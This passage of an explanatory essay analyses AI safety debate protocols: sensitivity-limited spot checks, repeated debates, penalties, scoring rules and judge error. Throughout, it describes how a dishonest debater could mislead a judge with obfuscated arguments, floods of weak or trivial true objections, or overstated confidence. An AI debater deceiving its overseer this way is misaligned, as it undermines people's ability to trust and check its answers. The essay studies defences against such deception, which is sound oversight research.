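| 55% | 1/11 | 11 | 32 |
| 50 of 99 | 1/50 | 50 | 149 |

The sensitivity in the table is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from research on how many questions an algorithm must ask. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that every set of errors that would overturn Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 of 99 papers, any 17 errors among the 66 overturn the majority, so he gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the sum is about 3.9.

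Bob then picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors must form one of the sets that would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. If the total weight of the list is at most 4, he picks an error at least a quarter of the time. He only needs to know how her conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of her answers are wrong.

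The test restricts arguments in which every step is necessary. A proof with a hundred such steps has a sensitivity of 100, because a single error invalidates it. With a limit of 4, Alice could use at most four necessary steps in each round, although she could divide each of them further in the next round. This hinders obfuscated arguments, but it also excludes some honest ones.

The test can also exclude honest arguments on close questions. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers really support the assumption, Alice has no honest list of these papers that passes. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because one should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and would fail if a single one changed. This is reasonable for the state of a scientific literature, but less helpful when the truth happens to be close. A higher limit would then admit the honest case but require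 more checks.

### What repeated checks guarantee

When Alice has to divide a sub-claim again, Bob must hit an error in every round to reach a lie that the judge can see. With a sensitivity limit of ρ and d rounds, his chance is at least:

(1 / ρ)^d

The debaters can raise this chance by repeating the whole debate. The next table assumes that each round has 99 sub-claims and a limit of 4.

| Rounds | Chance of exposing a lie in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance | Sub-claims at the bottom of the full tree |
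|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 3,067 | 9.5 billion |

The judge decides one sub-claim in each debate, so with three rounds she makes 191 decisions instead of almost a million. An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), also gives the debater with the correct answer the higher expected payoff. Li and colleagues note that this earlier protocol could reduce the judge's work here to a single decision, but the computing time would then grow with the size of the full tree and would usually be far too long.

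There is also a proof that no protocol can do much better if all it can do with the judge is ask her questions. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least 4 and there are three rounds, any method needs at least 58 decisions from the judge to give the right answer at least 95% of the time. With fewer questions, some set of sub-claims that could overturn the conclusion remains mostly unchecked, and the errors could be in that set. The proof assumes that the sub-claims at the bottom of the tree are all different. To improve on the bound, a designer would have to know something about how the judge reaches her decisions.

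The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for every question rather than only on average over many. Bob can also follow the same procedure whatever Alice does, whereas in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy may depend on how she lies. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. However, an honest Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim she lists, and the guarantee is a theorem about idealised debaters, not an experimental result with language models.

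### True points that barely matter

The protocol from Li and colleagues is easy to apply to the standard flood, although they did not design it against flooding. Suppose everyone agrees to add up the strengths of the true objections, and the attack on the claim succeeds if the total is at least 0.9, the strength of the one strong attacker. Alice files a hundred objections worth 0.05 each, so she needs at least 18 to be true. If fewer are, at least 83 are false, and checking one at random exposes her at least 83% of the time.

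If all hundred objections are true, every check confirms her list. She might object to closing the high street because some maps would go out of date or because delivery drivers would have to learn a new route, which are both true and slightly relevant. The protocol then reliably confirms that the total is 5, and the attack succeeds. The checks can only establish what the aggregation rule implies, so they can't stop a flood from succeeding if the rule rewards floods.

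The sensitivity test may even encourage a larger flood. With 18 weak objections, Alice needs every one, so her argument has a sensitivity of 18 and fails the test. With 23, she can lose five and still have the 18 she needs, and the sensitivity falls to 3.8, just under the limit of 4. With a hundred, it is 1.2. Extra arguments make her conclusion less fragile, so the test raises the number of objections she needs from 18 to 23 and then has no further effect.

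Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their own example by having each sub-claim state that a paper is correct and that it supports the original claim, so a sub-claim about a correct but irrelevant paper fails. For the high street, each sub-claim could state that the objection is true and would be a good reason to vote no even on its own. Alice's hundred trivial objections would then all fail. Under a majority rule, adding them to a few good ones would hurt her, because the good ones would no longer be a majority. Her opponent can't dilute her case this way, because only Alice writes the list.

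But this wording has the same drawback as a threshold on strength. Twenty small, independent clues would also fail, since none of them is a good reason on its own.

| What each sub-claim states | 100 false points | 100 true points worth 0.05 each | 20 independent clues worth 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point is true | fail | pass | pass |
| The point is true and a good reason on its own | fail | fail | fail |
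| The point is true and worth at least 0.05 | fail | pass | pass |

A trivial point looks the same as a clue when each is taken alone, so no wording in the table separates them. The clues differ in that they come from independent sources and nobody has left out the evidence on the other side. These are facts about the whole list, so Alice would have to state them in separate sub-claims.

Adding such a sub-claim weakens a random check only slightly. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption and also that her list includes every paper on the subject. Her conclusion depends on both statements. The sensitivity rises only from 4 to 5, so one random check still has at least a 20% chance of exposing a lie. If Bob knows which papers she left out, he can choose that sub-claim directly. But for an open-ended question, such as whether to close a street, it is unclear what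 a complete list of reasons would contain.

Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem with true claims that mislead. A dishonest debater can break a question down in the wrong way and then say only true things within that framework. If the rules force her opponent to dispute one of her claims, he has no false claim to dispute. They therefore add to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to continue the debate on that question and argue that the claims, though true, don't support the conclusion.

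This lets the honest debater answer the whole flood with a single reply. Unlike a general reply under the h-categoriser, it can remove the flood's effect completely, because the rest of the debate is about that reply. Her task is easy if the points are plainly irrelevant. If each one has a little weight, the judge has to decide how much a hundred such points add up to, which is the question the debate was supposed to break into simpler parts.

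The aggregation rule can also make a flood ineffective. If the attack succeeds only when at least one objection has a strength of 0.9, Alice names her strongest objection and Bob challenges it. One check is enough to decide whether the attack succeeds, and the other 99 objections have no effect. This combines the max-based approach with a spot check, so it also ignores weak evidence.

### Penalties for failed checks

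Random checks can deter lying without catching every lie if the fine is large enough. Suppose Alice gains 1 if a lie succeeds and pays a fine if a check exposes it. With a 1/4 chance of exposure, she loses on average by lying once the fine is more than 3. With three rounds and a 1/64 chance, the fine has to be more than 63. If the debaters repeat the one-round debate 11 times, the chance of exposure rises to 96% and a fine of 0.05 is enough. A designer can therefore use more checks and smaller fines when debaters can't pay large ones.

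Spot checks also reduce the work that a refundable deposit creates for the judge. With a deposit of 0.03 of the stake per argument, she has to check all hundred arguments. If she instead checks ten at random and charges 0.3 of the stake for each failure, debaters lose the same amount on average. But an honest debater who fails one check through bad luck loses ten times as much.

The penalty should also depend on how confident the debater was. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a statement that is 98% likely to be true, which an honest debater rates at 98% and a dishonest one at 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano propose a scoring rule based on how much probability each debater gave to what turned out to be true. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the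 honest one when the statement is true and 5.3 less when it is false, so she does worse on average. The same method could penalise a flooder who overstates her points.

Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, debaters also lose a small part of their score when they choose where the debate continues. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could keep returning the debate to the same question, so that it never reached a point the judge could decide.

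All these penalties apply to false or overstated claims. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their model because a debater only harms herself by telling a lie that her opponent can point out and the judge can test and punish. Debaters in the model therefore choose only which true statements to make. A flooder facing these penalties would probably replace her false points with true ones that barely matter, and these would pass every check unless the rules also tested relevance.

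### Mistakes by the judge

All these methods depend on the judge's decision about the last small point. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a correct statement because it conflicts with what they already believe. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges or giving more weight to the more reliable ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics in which the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favour the honest side. They say requiring this much confidence is probably unreasonable.

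Random checks magnify the judge's small errors, because an honest debater has to pass many checks. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct sub-claims. If one failure in 11 checks is enough to lose, an honest Alice loses 43% of the time. The judge can allow for this by counting failures. On average, an honest Alice would fail about 2 of 40 checks, and a liar would fail at least 11 if the judge also wrongly accepts 5% of false sub-claims.

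With three rounds, this remedy barely works. A liar may face the wrong sub-claim in only one debate in 64. In 1,000 debates, an honest Alice would fail about 50 and a liar might fail only 64, a difference that chance could easily produce. The error rate therefore limits how far the debaters can break a question down before the checks stop being useful to the judge.

These figures also assume that the judge's mistakes vary from check to check. Repeating a check doesn't help if the judge has a fixed prejudice, because she makes the same mistake every time. Li and colleagues define the correct answer by the judge's own decisions at the bottom of the tree, so they guarantee that the debate reaches the conclusion she would reach if she decided every sub-claim herself. If she tends to accept any true statement as a good reason, the protocol will reproduce that habit, and a flood of true but trivial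 points will succeed.
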